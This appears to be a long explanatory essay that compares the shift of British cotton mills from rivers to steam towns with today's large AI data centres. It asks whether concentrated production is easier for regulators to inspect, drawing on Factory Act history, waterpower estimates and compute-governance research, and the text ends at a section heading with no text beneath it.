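# Cotton mills and AI data centres: does concentrating production in a few places make it easier to oversee?

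## What does the comparison between mills and AI data centres claim?

Between about 1780 and 1850, British cotton spinning moved from water-powered mills along rural rivers to steam-powered mills clustered in towns, especially Manchester. In the same decades, Parliament began to limit working hours in the mills, first for children, through a series of laws known as the Factory Acts. The first was passed in 1802, and the Act of 1833 created government inspectors to enforce the rules.

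The companies that build the most capable AI systems now do so in very large data centres, some of which use as much electricity as a city. Governments are working out whether and how to monitor what happens inside them. The comparison with cotton mills suggests that concentrating production in a few large places makes it easier to oversee, because the state has fewer places to inspect. This argument combines several claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

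### Mills, wheels, engines and towns

A cotton mill was a building, usually several storeys high, where machines cleaned raw cotton, combed the fibres straight and twisted them into yarn. Families had long done this work at home with hand tools. Machines such as Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, needed more force than an arm could supply. In a mill, one turning shaft drove the machines on every floor through gears and belts, so the machines had to stand close to whatever turned the shaft.

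At first, a water wheel usually powered the mill. A stream pushes against paddles or fills buckets on the wheel's rim, and the wheel turns the shaft. The power depends on how much water arrives and how far it falls, so owners had to build beside a suitable river and had less power during droughts. Few people lived in many of these places, so some owners built a village, known as a factory colony, beside the mill to house their workers.

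Steam engines had pumped water out of mines since the early eighteenth century, but they only moved a beam up and down. The rotative engine, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton sold from the 1780s, converted that stroke into rotation, so a coal fire could drive a mill. Canals could carry coal, so a steam mill did not have to stand beside a waterfall. Mill towns grew where many steam mills stood near one another, with workers' streets, warehouses and machine-makers' shops packed between them. Historians still argue over why owners switched to steam, and cheaper power is only one possible reason.

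### Compute and the buildings that hold it

Compute is the computing capacity, or the amount of calculation, that developers use to build and run AI systems. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests or do work. A single inference uses far less compute than a training run, but users request so many that inference already took up most AI compute by early 2024.

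Both kinds of work happen in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that maps AI data centres from satellite images and permits, counts neighbouring buildings that run AI chips, usually less than 10 km apart, as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator. Such a campus is a single site, like a mill. Its IT power is the electrical capacity serving the computers, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to that.

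Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a widely used chip from the American designer Nvidia. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, one H100e works out to 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, the H100's peak rate with 8-bit numbers. This low-precision format suits most frontier training. The chip's peak rate with 16-bit numbers is about half as high.

H100e measures speed and FLOP measures a total, and an example shows how they relate. In October 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. Such a legal cutoff is called a compute threshold. Chips do not sustain their peak speed, and Sastry and colleagues assume 30 per cent of it in one of their estimates. At that rate, a single H100 working in 8-bit would need more than 5,000 years to reach the threshold, and a hundred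 thousand of them would need about 20 days.

### Why regulators look at compute

Compute governance means overseeing AI by measuring, reporting or restricting the compute it needs. The usual argument for it comes from Sastry and colleagues, who say that compute has four properties to a greater degree than the other inputs to AI.

Compute is detectable because large AI systems need so much space and power. The AI supercomputers of early 2024 held tens of thousands of chips, drew up to dozens of megawatts and sat in buildings the size of several football fields, which needed permits and a power supply. The largest campus that Epoch AI tracks now has more than 1,200 MW of IT power. Analysts can recognise such sites from above by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and substations, but they do miss some. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious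 fans outside, and an owner who wanted to hide a data centre might build it underground or inside another industrial plant. Even when analysts find a building, they can't tell from that alone which model, if any, is being trained there.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two customers also cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Access to ideas is harder to restrict. The US government tried to do this with the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

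Officials can also quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas there is no good way to count talent.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work.

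These properties make control feasible, but not necessarily wise. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Heim, Anderljung and two other co-authors, warns that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench the powerful. It also notes that some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, so a dangerous model trained with that much compute would fall far below a threshold of 10^26.

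In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeated the 2024 paper's list to argue for checking what AI developers claim about their systems. It added a property at the start of the list, that compute is necessary because frontier training needs so much of it. It also changed the last property from a concentrated supply chain to the concentration of compute itself, meaning that few companies have enough compute and that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Because of this concentration, a verification system would need the consent of fewer parties.

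Ownership concentration (the share that the few largest owners control) is different from site concentration (the share at the few largest sites), because a single company could spread its chips over a hundred towns and a hundred companies could rent space in one building. Only site concentration resembles the crowding of mills into towns. The owner of the chips may also not be their user. Epoch AI lists the two separately, and at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the owner is Oracle and the user is OpenAI.

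Sastry and colleagues come close to the geographical point in one sentence, where they write that much frontier compute is governable because it is "hosted in a relatively small number of data centers". They caution that multi-site training, in which data centres in different places share one run, could make the work harder to detect if it became practical.

### "AI factories" and "factory towns"

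People who call data centres factories are mostly making a point about something other than oversight. According to van Pelt's *What Is an AI Factory, Actually?*, two Harvard professors used the phrase "AI factory" in 2020 for a way of organising a company. Fierce Network's *What is an AI factory?* says the phrase caught on as a name for a building in June 2024, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that several companies would build AI factories with Nvidia equipment. "The next industrial revolution has begun," Huang said in a speech that No Jitter reported.

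NVIDIA's *AI Factory* has since compared these sites with the factories of the industrial revolution, except that they turn data and electricity into "intelligence and tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). NVIDIA is a supplier describing what its customers will get for their money, and it does not discuss oversight. It also measures a factory's output in tokens, and therefore in inference, whereas regulators worry more about training, which is what compute thresholds apply to.

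Other writers have used the comparison for their own purposes. *Stop calling it the cloud. It's a factory* (Sracic, 2026) likens AI to steelmaking, as a manufacturing process that needs plant and blue-collar labour. *The Data Center Is The New Factory Town*, a June 2026 essay by the technology writer Frank Diana, looks at the places around the buildings and is more careful about the differences. The old factory town brought in workers, and with them came housing, shops, suppliers and labour disputes. A data-centre town brings in power, water, land and capital, but may employ only dozens or low hundreds of people after construction. Diana's subject is the bargain between companies and their neighbours, who can at least oppose a permit or ask who is paying for the substation. But the difference in labour also matters for inspection, because the workers in a mill, who could number in the hundreds,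 were all possible witnesses.

Specialists in compute governance have tended to compare AI with uranium rather than cotton. Sastry and colleagues liken training an AI model to enriching uranium, because both are slow, expensive and hard to hide. Nuclear inspectors have also kept accounts of uranium for decades. Sastry and colleagues concede that the match is inexact, because chips do the processing, whereas uranium is the material being processed. A cotton mill fits better on this point, since chips correspond to spinning machines and data to raw cotton. The comparison with cotton is weaker for the finished product, because a mill had to spin every pound of yarn, while anyone who holds a trained model can copy it.

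### Four claims in one comparison

Steam power freed mill owners from having to build beside rivers. The equivalent for AI would be a new supply of electricity that let developers build wherever they liked. On-site generation is the obvious candidate, and Diana describes developers pursuing gas-fired microgrids, nuclear purchase agreements and plans for small reactors. But Epoch AI finds that even campuses with their own generation almost always connect to the grid at some point. A developer looking for a site with a gigawatt of power may have more in common with Arkwright, looking for a stretch of falling water, than with the steam-mill owners of Manchester.

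The comparison also claims that production gathered in a few places. Something besides the freedom to build anywhere must have drawn mill owners together, because that freedom would equally have let them spread out. For AI, the claim is that a growing share of compute sits at a few sites. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of nearly 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

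The most important claim for policy is that concentrated production is easier to inspect. The Act of 1833 provided four inspectors for the whole country. Leonard Horner served as an inspector for 26 years, mainly in the textile district of Lancashire, and Martin's *Leonard Horner* judges him the most influential of the early inspectors. When mills are close together, an inspector spends less time travelling and more time inside them. By the same reasoning, a small staff could oversee much of the world's frontier AI training by monitoring a few campuses.

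"Less ground to cover" confuses the number of mills with the distance between them, though. Concentrating mills in a town can shorten inspectors' journeys while increasing the number of mills they have to visit. For data centres, distance hardly matters. The shortage is more likely to be of people who can tell what the machines are doing, because a training run isn't visible to someone walking past the racks in the way that a child working on a mill floor was. Missing something may also do more harm, because a model is so easy to copy.

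Nobody seems to have argued in print that cotton mills were easier to inspect because they were close together, and that AI data centres will be easier to oversee for the same reason. The closest argument is Masley's suggestion, in *Other large industries show how impoverished the data center debate is*, that if many small steel mills replaced one enormous one, none of them would get as much environmental scrutiny. *When the AI boom subsides, the data centers will remain* makes the converse point that data centres distributed among people's homes would be harder to regulate. The You On AI Encyclopedia's *Factory Acts* applies the example of the four inspectors of 1833 to AI, as a case of enforcement capacity arriving late, but it doesn't mention how close together the mills were.

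The history of steamboat inspection suggests that geographic concentration may not be the main factor in oversight. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, draws its lessons for AI law partly from American steamboat inspection. An 1838 act left local judges to appoint inspectors and never defined a safe boiler, so standards varied by region. Detailed rules followed in 1852, but local officials still administered them, and boats kept exploding. The reform that lasted came in 1871, when Congress set up a single federal service whose inspectors had to meet uniform qualifications, even though the boats had not become more geographically concentrated.

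Lastly, Lancashire eventually lost its lead in cotton manufacture to mills overseas. If AI data centres also move, oversight that depends on their current locations will become less effective. According to Diana, building is already spreading from established hubs such as Northern Virginia into rural counties. Some of it is moving to places with fewer rules. Inside Climate News' *A New Era of Data Center Development* reports that developers in Texas are racing to build outside city limits, where the county cannot regulate land use. A national inspectorate can still oversee data centres there, but not abroad, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that AI developers can get round some hardware checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. To escape inspection, a Lancashire spinner would have had to find a mill in another country and workers to run it.

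## Why did cotton mills move from rivers to towns?

Steam engines let mill owners leave the rivers, but most cotton manufacturers went on using water for at least four decades after Watt patented his rotative engine in 1784. Some historians argue that the rivers then ran short of power, others that steam became cheaper or that owners wanted the workers who lived in towns. The comparison with data centres depends on which of these reasons drew the mills together.

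### How much power a river gives

Jonell, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British "Cottonopolis"*, give the standard formula for the power of a water wheel:

P = η × ρ × g × Q × h

Here P is the power in watts, and η is the efficiency, the share of the water's energy that reaches the machinery. The density of water, ρ, is 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and the acceleration due to gravity, g, is 9.81 metres per second squared. Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, and h is the height the water falls, in metres.

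Suppose a waterwheel is driven by one cubic metre of water a second falling 10 metres. At 40 per cent efficiency, which Jonell and colleagues assume for British mills, the wheel delivers 0.4 × 1,000 × 9.81 × 1 × 10 = 39,240 watts, or about 39 kW (53 horsepower). This is more than twice the output of an average iron wheel or Boulton and Watt engine in the early nineteenth century.

A more efficient wheel could get more power from the same stream, but otherwise a mill owner who wanted more power needed a greater flow of water or a higher fall. Producing 20 horsepower takes 0.38 cubic metres of water a second with a fall of 10 metres, and five times as much, 1.9 cubic metres a second, with a fall of 2 metres.

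Both the fall and the flow depend on the place. The fall comes from the slope of the riverbed. Owners used it by building a weir and leading the water along a gently sloping channel until it stood well above the river. The flow comes from rain on the land upstream, minus what evaporates or soaks away. To supply one cubic metre a second all year, 50 square kilometres of land would have to shed about 63 centimetres of water. Streams on high ground are steep but have little land above them to collect rain. Jonell and colleagues found on old maps that about 90 per cent of mills were below 200 metres and hardly any were above 300. Owners also could not send the power to a better place, because electric transmission was still decades away.

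The flow also changed with the weather. In 1833 Samuel Greg told a parliamentary inquiry that floods occasionally stopped work for a day or more at Quarry Bank, his family's 90-horsepower mill near Manchester, and that in dry seasons the mill did only three-quarters of its daily work for weeks. A book-keeper at a mill near Bingley, in Yorkshire, said that the normal 13-hour day could shrink to six in a dry summer. *The Origins of Fossil Capital* (Malm, 2013) quotes both men and explains that owners sent workers home when the water failed, called them back with a bell and made them work longer on other days, until laws on working hours restricted the practice.

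### Forty years of slow change

The Robinson brothers installed the first rotative engine in a cotton mill in 1786, at Papplewick in Nottinghamshire. They found coal too expensive, so they returned to water power and built reservoirs to increase the water supply. Manchester's first rotative engine for cotton followed in 1790. By 1800, according to Malm, British cotton mills had 84 Boulton and Watt engines and around a thousand water wheels. Owners were still fitting new mills with very large wheels in the boom of 1823–25. Steam overtook water in the cotton industry at some point between the mid-1820s and the late 1830s.

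Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives figures for the whole British economy, which come from a thesis by the historian John Kanefsky:

| Horsepower | 1800 | 1830 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 35,000 | 160,000 | 2,060,000 |
| Water | 120,000 | 160,000 | 230,000 |

Water power grew by more than 40 per cent between 1830 and 1870, while steam power grew almost thirteenfold. In the United States, steam did not overtake water until the 1860s.

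In 1838 steam supplied about 54 per cent of the cotton industry's power nationally and 73 per cent in Lancashire, according to *The Location of the UK Cotton Textiles Industry in 1838* (Crafts and Wolf, 2013). These figures, like most of the numbers in this debate, come from that year's Factory Return, a survey of mills by the new factory inspectors. The inspectors' returns were not always reliable. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) compares a later return with the census for Suffolk. The inspectors listed three silk works there in 1870, with 630 workers, but the census a few months later counted 1,708 people in silk manufacture. That comparison covers a different industry and decade, but it is a reason to treat the 1838 figures as approximate.

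### Did the rivers run short?

In 1835 Edward Baines, a historian of the cotton trade, argued that without steam, a shortage of water power would have held the industry back. Some twentieth-century historians developed this into the idea of a national energy crisis. Gordon (1983) tested that idea in *Cost and Use of Water Power during Industrialization in New England and Great Britain* by working out how much power the rivers could have supplied.

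Gordon estimated the potential water power of rivers in the textile districts from their drainage areas, falls and slopes, leaving out sites where a mill would have cost too much to build. He then compared this potential with the water power in use in 1838. Malm reports that mills were using 3.4 per cent of the potential of the Irwell, which runs through Manchester. The highest share among eleven rivers was 7.2 per cent, on the Spodden, a small river near Rochdale. Gordon concluded that the industry could have kept growing on cheap water power by spreading into new districts.

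Jonell and colleagues repeated the exercise for the whole of Britain with much more detailed data. They used a terrain map with a 50-metre grid to calculate how far each river falls from one point to the next, and they estimated the flow from rainfall minus evaporation. Systematic weather records begin too late to cover the period, so they used records from 1891–1901, a dry decade that they consider the closest match to the early nineteenth century.

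They also compiled a catalogue of more than 26,000 mill sites from old maps to see where people had built mills, and they excluded moorland, peat and everything above 300 metres from their estimate of usable water power. They then divided the water power that textile mills reported in 1838 by what the remaining stretches of river could have supplied at 40 per cent efficiency.

Their results support Gordon for the country as a whole. Textile mills used no more than 14 per cent of the available water power in any county, and less than 2 per cent in most. But a county is a large area, and the mills had crowded into a few valleys. They used about 26 per cent of the available power across the Mersey Basin, which includes Greater Manchester. They used 40 per cent on the Irwell, and from 41 to 153 per cent on some of its upper branches.

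The two estimates for the Irwell, 3.4 and 40 per cent, differ by a factor of nearly twelve. Much of the gap comes from different estimates of how much power the rivers could supply. Even before excluding unused land, Jonell and colleagues' figures average 29 to 44 per cent of Gordon's. Excluding the high ground cuts the potential of the valleys around Manchester by roughly another 55 per cent. Together, these two differences would multiply Gordon's percentage by five to eight. Jonell and colleagues also used the complete Factory Return, including textile industries that Gordon left out, which may account for the rest of the gap.

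A river cannot supply 153 per cent of its power. The percentages are probably too high, because the Factory Return recorded the capacity of the wheels and Jonell and colleagues assume that every mill was running at once. Some wheels may also have reused water that a steam engine had pumped back up. But Jonell and colleagues' conclusion does not depend on these assumptions. Even if all the water in the Spodden had turned wheels at 100 per cent efficiency, which no wheel can reach, the mills would have needed nearly 57 per cent of the river's power to run at their reported capacity.

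A river also becomes expensive to use well before it reaches its limit, because the best sites are taken first and neighbours begin to fight over water. Jonell and colleagues cite modern studies of hydropower in New England, in which the cost of adding capacity climbs steeply once users take more than about 24 per cent of the potential. Almost every river basin around Manchester had passed that threshold, though a modern figure is only a rough guide to the costs of a nineteenth-century weir.

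Water power was therefore scarce around Manchester but plentiful in most other places. An owner on the Irwell who needed more of it could in principle have moved, but Jonell and colleagues consider this impractical because the owner would have left behind trained workers, skilled craftsmen and established markets. Their explanation relies on the area's attractions as well as its rivers, since the shortage affected only owners who had a reason to stay.

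### Was steam cheaper?

Where an owner could get a good site, water cost less than steam. The historian Stanley Chapman, whom Malm cites, put the cost of power in a cotton mill in 1840 at £86 per horsepower for steam and £59 for water. These are probably installation costs, because Crafts puts the annual cost of a steam horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill much lower, at about £20 in 1830 and £13 in 1850. Thomas Worsley, a Stockport shopkeeper, described a similar gap to the inquiry of 1833, saying he could hire power in the countryside around Manchester for a third less than in the town.

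The owner of an engine also had to keep buying coal. In 1849 the manager of Quarry Bank calculated that replacing the mill's 100-horsepower water wheel with an engine of the same capacity would cost an extra £274 a year.

A fall in the price of steam also does not easily explain the timing. In *Steam Power and British Industrialization to 1860* (1978), Nick von Tunzelmann found little decline in the money cost of steam power in Manchester between 1800 and the late 1830s. Other prices fell over much of that time, so steam power became slightly more expensive in real terms. High-pressure engines, which used much less coal, became economical in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. By then steam had overtaken water power in the cotton industry.

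Yarn quality may have played some part. Machines that were driven unevenly spun uneven yarn, and according to Malm even the best workshops could not build a steam engine that turned as smoothly as a water wheel until the mid-1830s. From 1835 to 1838 the steam power of cotton mills in Lancashire and Cheshire rose by 62 per cent. Better engines could have removed one reason for staying with water, although Kanefsky found that water-spun cotton kept its better reputation throughout the 1830s.

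Von Tunzelmann also estimated that replacing every stationary steam engine in Britain in 1800 with water or wind power would have cost only 0.2 per cent of national income. Crafts, using a related method, found that steam added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830.

Bottomley objects that such estimates assume water or wind could always have done the work of a steam engine. He argues from evidence in Suffolk that, in some circumstances, only steam could meet even a modest need for power. Chapman's comparison has a similar problem in the valleys around Manchester. His £59 is a useful guide to the cost of water power where a site was available, but a mill owner on the Spodden in 1838 probably could not have bought another 50 horsepower at a price near that.

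### Finding workers for a river mill

Malm argues that owners accepted the higher cost of steam because it gave them more power over their workers. His case starts with the factory colonies. When Arkwright built his mill at Cromford, on the Derwent in Derbyshire, he had to bring in workers from the towns and build a village for them. Other owners did the same along the rivers of northern Britain, paying for cottages and usually a chapel, a Sunday school and a shop. Few country people wanted to work long hours under supervision, so the owners advertised in cities as far away as London and offered gardens, milk cows and sick clubs to persuade people to come and stay.

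In 1826 a writer in the *Glasgow Mechanics' Magazine*, signing as a "practical spinner", compared the costs of water-powered and steam-powered mills. He calculated that water was cheaper by £1 10s. per horsepower, even after counting the rent, the dam and the transport of materials. But a comparison of wheels with engines leaves out the capital needed to build a village and the time lost in collecting a regular set of workers, which he thought more than cancelled the saving.

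Many people who recommended steam at the time said it let owners build mills where workers already lived. John Kennedy, a partner in one of Manchester's largest fine-spinning firms, wrote in 1818 that manufacturers had found it preferable to "place the power amongst the people". The engineer John Farey wrote in his 1827 treatise on the steam engine that engines could stand in towns, "where labourers are easily procured". In 1833 the economist John McCulloch conceded that water was often as cheap as steam and sometimes much cheaper. He thought the engine's real advantage was that an owner could build among people already used to industrial work.

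Malm thinks this advantage became decisive after 1824, when Parliament repealed the Combination Laws, which had banned trade unions. A wave of strikes followed. Town mill owners could dismiss strikers and hire others, and Kennedy's firm boasted that it replaced anyone who had not arrived by eight or nine o'clock on a Monday morning.

In a colony, every replacement worker had to come from elsewhere and needed a house. The Ashworth brothers, who ran water mills near Bolton, sacked the leaders of a strike in 1830 and then struggled to find new spinners. In 1835 Henry Ashworth complained that he had never known such a shortage of workers in the neighbourhood. The Gregs bought steam mills in the towns of Lancaster and Bury in 1826, and by 1832 the Lancaster mill was larger than Quarry Bank.

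The strikes cannot explain why the change began. Manchester spinners had been installing engines since 1790, and Kennedy made his remark six years before the repeal. Towns were also the centres of union activity, so owners did not escape it by moving there. Labour was not cheaper in the towns either. Malm notes that wages were generally lower in the countryside, and Crafts and Wolf describe Lancashire in the late 1830s as a high-wage area. The towns offered a large supply of people who already knew the work. The sources therefore support Malm more strongly on the difficulty of hiring than on the wish to control workers, although the two are related because workers who are easy to replace are easier to discipline. Malm accepts that other causes contributed.

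### Robert Thom's empty waterfalls

The engineer Robert Thom gave Scottish mill owners an unusually good chance to choose water power over steam. He had doubled the water supply of his own cotton mill at Rothesay with aqueducts and reservoirs, and he then designed a much larger scheme, the Shaws' Water-Works, at Greenock, down the Clyde from Glasgow. It opened in 1827 and, by one account, could supply more power than all the steam engines in and around Glasgow.

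Seven years later, about thirty of its waterfalls still had no tenant. Thom reported that steam power in Glasgow cost about £20 per horsepower, nearly seven times as much as water power at Greenock, yet manufacturers had built a great many steam mills in Glasgow in the meantime. He attributed this to Glasgow's position as the centre of Scottish trade and its "trained population ready for such Factories".

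Thom was trying to let waterfalls, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate the appeal of Glasgow. His figure for the cost of steam also matches Crafts's annual figure for 1830. A shortage of water power cannot explain the owners' choice, because Jonell and colleagues find that textile mills on the River Cart, in the cotton district west of Glasgow, were using only 3 to 11 per cent of the river's power. But Thom mentioned both trade and workers, so his experience does not show which mattered more.

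The *Manchester Guardian* proposed a similar scheme for the Irwell. Engineers designed the reservoirs, but nobody built them. In *Fleeing the Flowing Commons*, Malm (2014) attributes the failure of such schemes to competition between manufacturers, who would have had to coordinate their water use, accept a common plan and share construction costs. A mill owner could buy a steam engine without his neighbours' agreement.

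The shortage around Manchester was therefore partly a failure of cooperation. Mills on the Irwell as a whole were using 40 per cent of the river's potential, and reservoirs could have made much more of it usable by storing floodwater for the dry weeks. Reservoirs would have helped less on small branches such as the Spodden, where the mills already had more wheels than the river could drive, because storage cannot add to the year's rainfall.

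### Engines beside wheels

Many owners used steam without leaving the river. In the earliest arrangement, a pumping engine lifted the water that had passed over the wheel back to the top to turn the wheel again, so the mill needed very little river water. *The Steam Revolution*, a history of the engine, describes how Arkwright built a mill of this kind at Shudehill, in the centre of Manchester, in 1782. He later installed Watt's rotative engines there.

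Jonell and colleagues count at least 213 of these returning engines in British industry by the start of the nineteenth century. Of the 64 that historians have linked to cotton mills, 24 stood in the Upper Mersey Basin. They are some of the best evidence that water was short there, because an owner would hardly have burned coal to lift water if the river had supplied enough. Other mills kept a rotative engine in reserve. Quarry Bank installed its first steam engines in 1810 to assist its wheels and guard against water shortages. In many other parts of Britain, factories that combined steam and water power drew most of their power from water until at least the 1870s.

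An owner who already had a weir, a wheel and a mill building could save money by adding a steam engine there instead of starting again in a town. Crafts and Wolf looked for this effect in the records of 1,823 mills in 1838, dividing the United Kingdom into 148 areas. Areas with strong, steady rivers had more steam engines, even allowing for coal prices, distance to ports and the size of the surrounding population. Once Crafts and Wolf also allowed for the number of water wheels in each area, this link was no longer statistically significant. They infer that owners put engines where they had already invested in water power.

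Saying that the mills moved is therefore a simplification. Some firms, such as the Gregs, shifted their investment from a river to a town. But Crafts and Wolf say that the industry's geographical spread generally shrank, as mills in the existing centres survived and grew while others closed.

They also find that only 20 of the 1,823 mills stood where coal cost more than average and the rivers were weaker than average, so nearly every mill had at least one reasonable source of power. They estimate that coal prices had little effect on whether a place had a cotton mill, but a strong effect on how many people its mills employed. Moving coal ten miles overland could make it cost twice as much as it did at the pit. In the early 1840s a ton cost 4s. 2d. at Leigh, in Lancashire, and 40s. at Bradfield, in Berkshire. Steam mills therefore didn't need to be near a waterfall, but they had much higher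 fuel costs if they were far from cheap coal.

Being near a large population mattered even more. Crafts and Wolf measured this by adding up the 1801 population, giving less weight to people who lived further away. They estimate that a 1.6 per cent increase in this measure would offset a 10 per cent rise in the price of coal, whereas river flow would have to increase by 44 per cent to do the same. The measure stands for everything that comes with a crowded industrial district, including workers, suppliers and customers. They had no figures for cotton wages in 1838, so they could not isolate the effect of the supply of trained workers, which Malm emphasises.

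### Different reasons in different places

The argument that mills moved because water power was scarce is strongest for the valleys around Manchester. Mill owners there began buying steam engines to supplement their water wheels in the 1780s, and as the mills grew they needed more power than the rivers could supply. Scarcity does not explain why Glasgow manufacturers chose steam, because cheap water power was available a few miles away. The attraction of trained workers and established trade could explain the move in both cities. It could also explain why remote mill colonies in the hills declined in the 1830s, when strikes and labour shortages made them a poor investment. The price of steam power explains little of the change before the 1840s, although cheap coal helped to determine which towns could grow.

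Around Manchester, the causes reinforced one another. Owners opened mills there to be near workers and the trade, and each new mill took more power from the same few rivers. This gave the next owner another reason to buy a steam engine. With an engine, he could stay in the district, and his workers and machines made it more attractive to others.

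## Did the move to towns leave fewer mills to watch?

Concentration can mean fewer mills, larger mills or mills closer together. Only the first would have shortened an inspector's list of mills. As steam spread through the British cotton industry, mills became more clustered, but their number grew several-fold and most stayed small or medium-sized.

### From 143 mills to 1,823

UMass Dartmouth's *Number of Cotton Factories in Great Britain, 1787 and 1835* (2017) reproduces an 1847 table of mills by county. There were 143 mills in 1787, the year after the Robinsons installed their engine at Papplewick, and 1,263 at work in 1835. The Factory Return of 1838, which Crafts and Wolf analyse, lists 1,823 mills.

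| | 1787 | 1835 | 1838 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton mills | 143 | 1,263 | 1,823 |
| Workers per mill | no figure | 175 | 143 |
| Mills in Lancashire | 41 (29%) | 683 (54%) | 1,125 (62%) |

The figure for 1787 is probably too low. Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) point out in *After the great inventions* that many early spinning machines stood in workers' homes or converted buildings, which left fewer records than the big water mills. Historians have since identified about 360 water-powered spinning mills that existed by the mid-1790s. Even from that starting point, the number of mills had more than tripled by 1835.

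The increase of 560 mills between 1835 and 1838 is also uncertain. Steam power in Lancashire and Cheshire grew quickly in those years, so much of the increase may be real. But the 1838 figure includes weaving factories, and the two returns may be based on different definitions of a mill.

The industry kept growing. In Preston, north-west of Manchester, the number of mills doubled from 23 in 1834 to 46 in 1847, according to Preston History's *Social and Political Leadership in Preston 1820-60*. The factory return of 1850 was the first to count spindles, the rods that twist and wind the yarn. It recorded 20.9 million, compared with 4.7 million in an incomplete survey of 1811. In 1907, Lancashire alone had 1,063 spinning mills, according to figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1912).

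Mills also multiplied outside the main cotton district. The number in Lancashire and Cheshire rose from 49 in 1787 to 792 in 1835, while the number in the rest of the country rose from 94 to 471. Berkshire and Westmorland lost the few they had, but Derbyshire grew from 22 mills to 93 and Scotland from 19 to 159. At least until 1835, Lancashire gained its lead mainly by growing faster than other places.

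### Large machines in middling mills

Spinning machines got larger over the same period. Maw and colleagues collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements for machinery from 1780 to 1835 and found that the mule, the machine that came to dominate the industry, grew the most. Larger machines needed fewer workers per spindle, so a mill could spin much more yarn without employing more people. The average workforce fell from 175 in 1835 to 143 in 1838, although small weaving factories may explain some of the fall.

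Owners could build very large mills outside towns. Malm writes that in the 1820s a 60-horsepower steam engine was unusually powerful, while several water mills in northern England and Scotland had between 300 and 500 horsepower.

Crafts and Wolf's estimates suggest that steam led to larger mills, while towns led to more but smaller ones. One per cent cheaper coal went with about 1.6 per cent more workers per mill. One per cent better access to population went with 4.6 per cent more mills and 2.7 per cent fewer workers per mill. Both links with population come from comparing Lancashire with the rest of the United Kingdom. Within Lancashire, where Crafts and Wolf had only 31 areas to compare, neither is statistically significant.

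Preston's mills were larger than those in most places, averaging about 300 workers in 1847. Two employers had more than 1,000 workers and nine others had more than 500, but 19 had fewer than 150. Manchester had a similar range. One early nineteenth-century list of its factories includes Kennedy's firm, with 1,126 workers, and Benjamin and William Sandford, with 139.

Many people at the time feared that large firms would drive out small ones. The historian V. A. C. Gatrell argued in 1977 that this fear was groundless in Lancashire in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, and Preston History reaches the same conclusion for Preston. Gatrell thought many firms stayed small because their owners preferred it, while other economic historians point to the difficulty of raising capital.

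### What it cost to start

Horrocks, Miller and Co., the largest cotton firm in Preston, had £423,483 of capital and profits on its books in 1836. That sum covers several mills and includes more than buildings and machinery. An 1844 valuation for local taxes is a better guide to fixed capital, the money invested in buildings and equipment. It lists the Horrocks mills at a combined £61,376, while 21 of the 30 mills on the list were worth less than £8,000 each.

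Slater's Mill in Carlisle had 24,480 mule spindles when it came up for sale in 1817. In 1795 Kennedy's firm was selling new 144-spindle mules for £33 each. At that price, the 170 mules needed to match Slater's total would have cost £5,610, not including a building, an engine or the machines that prepared the cotton.

A beginner could spend far less. In 1801 a seller in Lancashire advertised used mules with 144 to 168 spindles for £10 to £12 each, so five would have cost £60 at most. Used machines were plentiful because so many firms failed. The *Manchester Mercury* reported in 1815 that four-fifths of the people who had started spinning factories in and around the town had failed. Even at Horrocks, annual profit fell from £30,432 in 1836 to £460 in 1837.

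As firms failed and new ones started, the employers changed much faster than the buildings. Preston History found 188 cotton firms in the town's records between 1815 and 1869, though the directories never listed many more than 70 at once. Some of these firms had no mill and gave out yarn to weavers who worked at home. The mill owners included a grocer, a barrister and a surgeon who employed 55 people and had a 35-horsepower engine.

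### Renting a room and a drive shaft

A small firm did not need its own building. Under a "room and power" arrangement, a mill owner let out floors or rooms, and the rent included a share of the engine's power. Islington Mill's *Room and Power* describes a surviving mill of this kind, whose engine house once took up part of the ground floor.

Brownsfield Mill, which opened in 1825 in the Manchester factory district of Ancoats, worked the same way. According to the Mills Archive, an engine inside the building turned upright shafts that carried the power from floor to floor. On each floor, these drove long horizontal shafts fixed to the columns. A tenant could bring in machines, connect them to the nearest shaft with belts and start spinning without buying an engine or a boiler.

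Lloyd-Jones (1989), in *Manchester*, reports that two-thirds of the town's spinning factories had more than one tenant in 1815. That means there were at least five tenancies for every three factories, and there may well have been more. The figure comes from research that Lloyd-Jones did with other historians, using local poor-tax assessment books. Officials assessed every occupier separately, even one who rented only part of a building.

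A count of mill buildings leaves out many of the employers an inspector had to deal with, because several could share one building, much as a count of data centres leaves out customers who share a site. A firm such as Horrocks could also own several mills, and in 1847 Preston had 46 mills but only 40 cotton firms.

### How close together the mills stood

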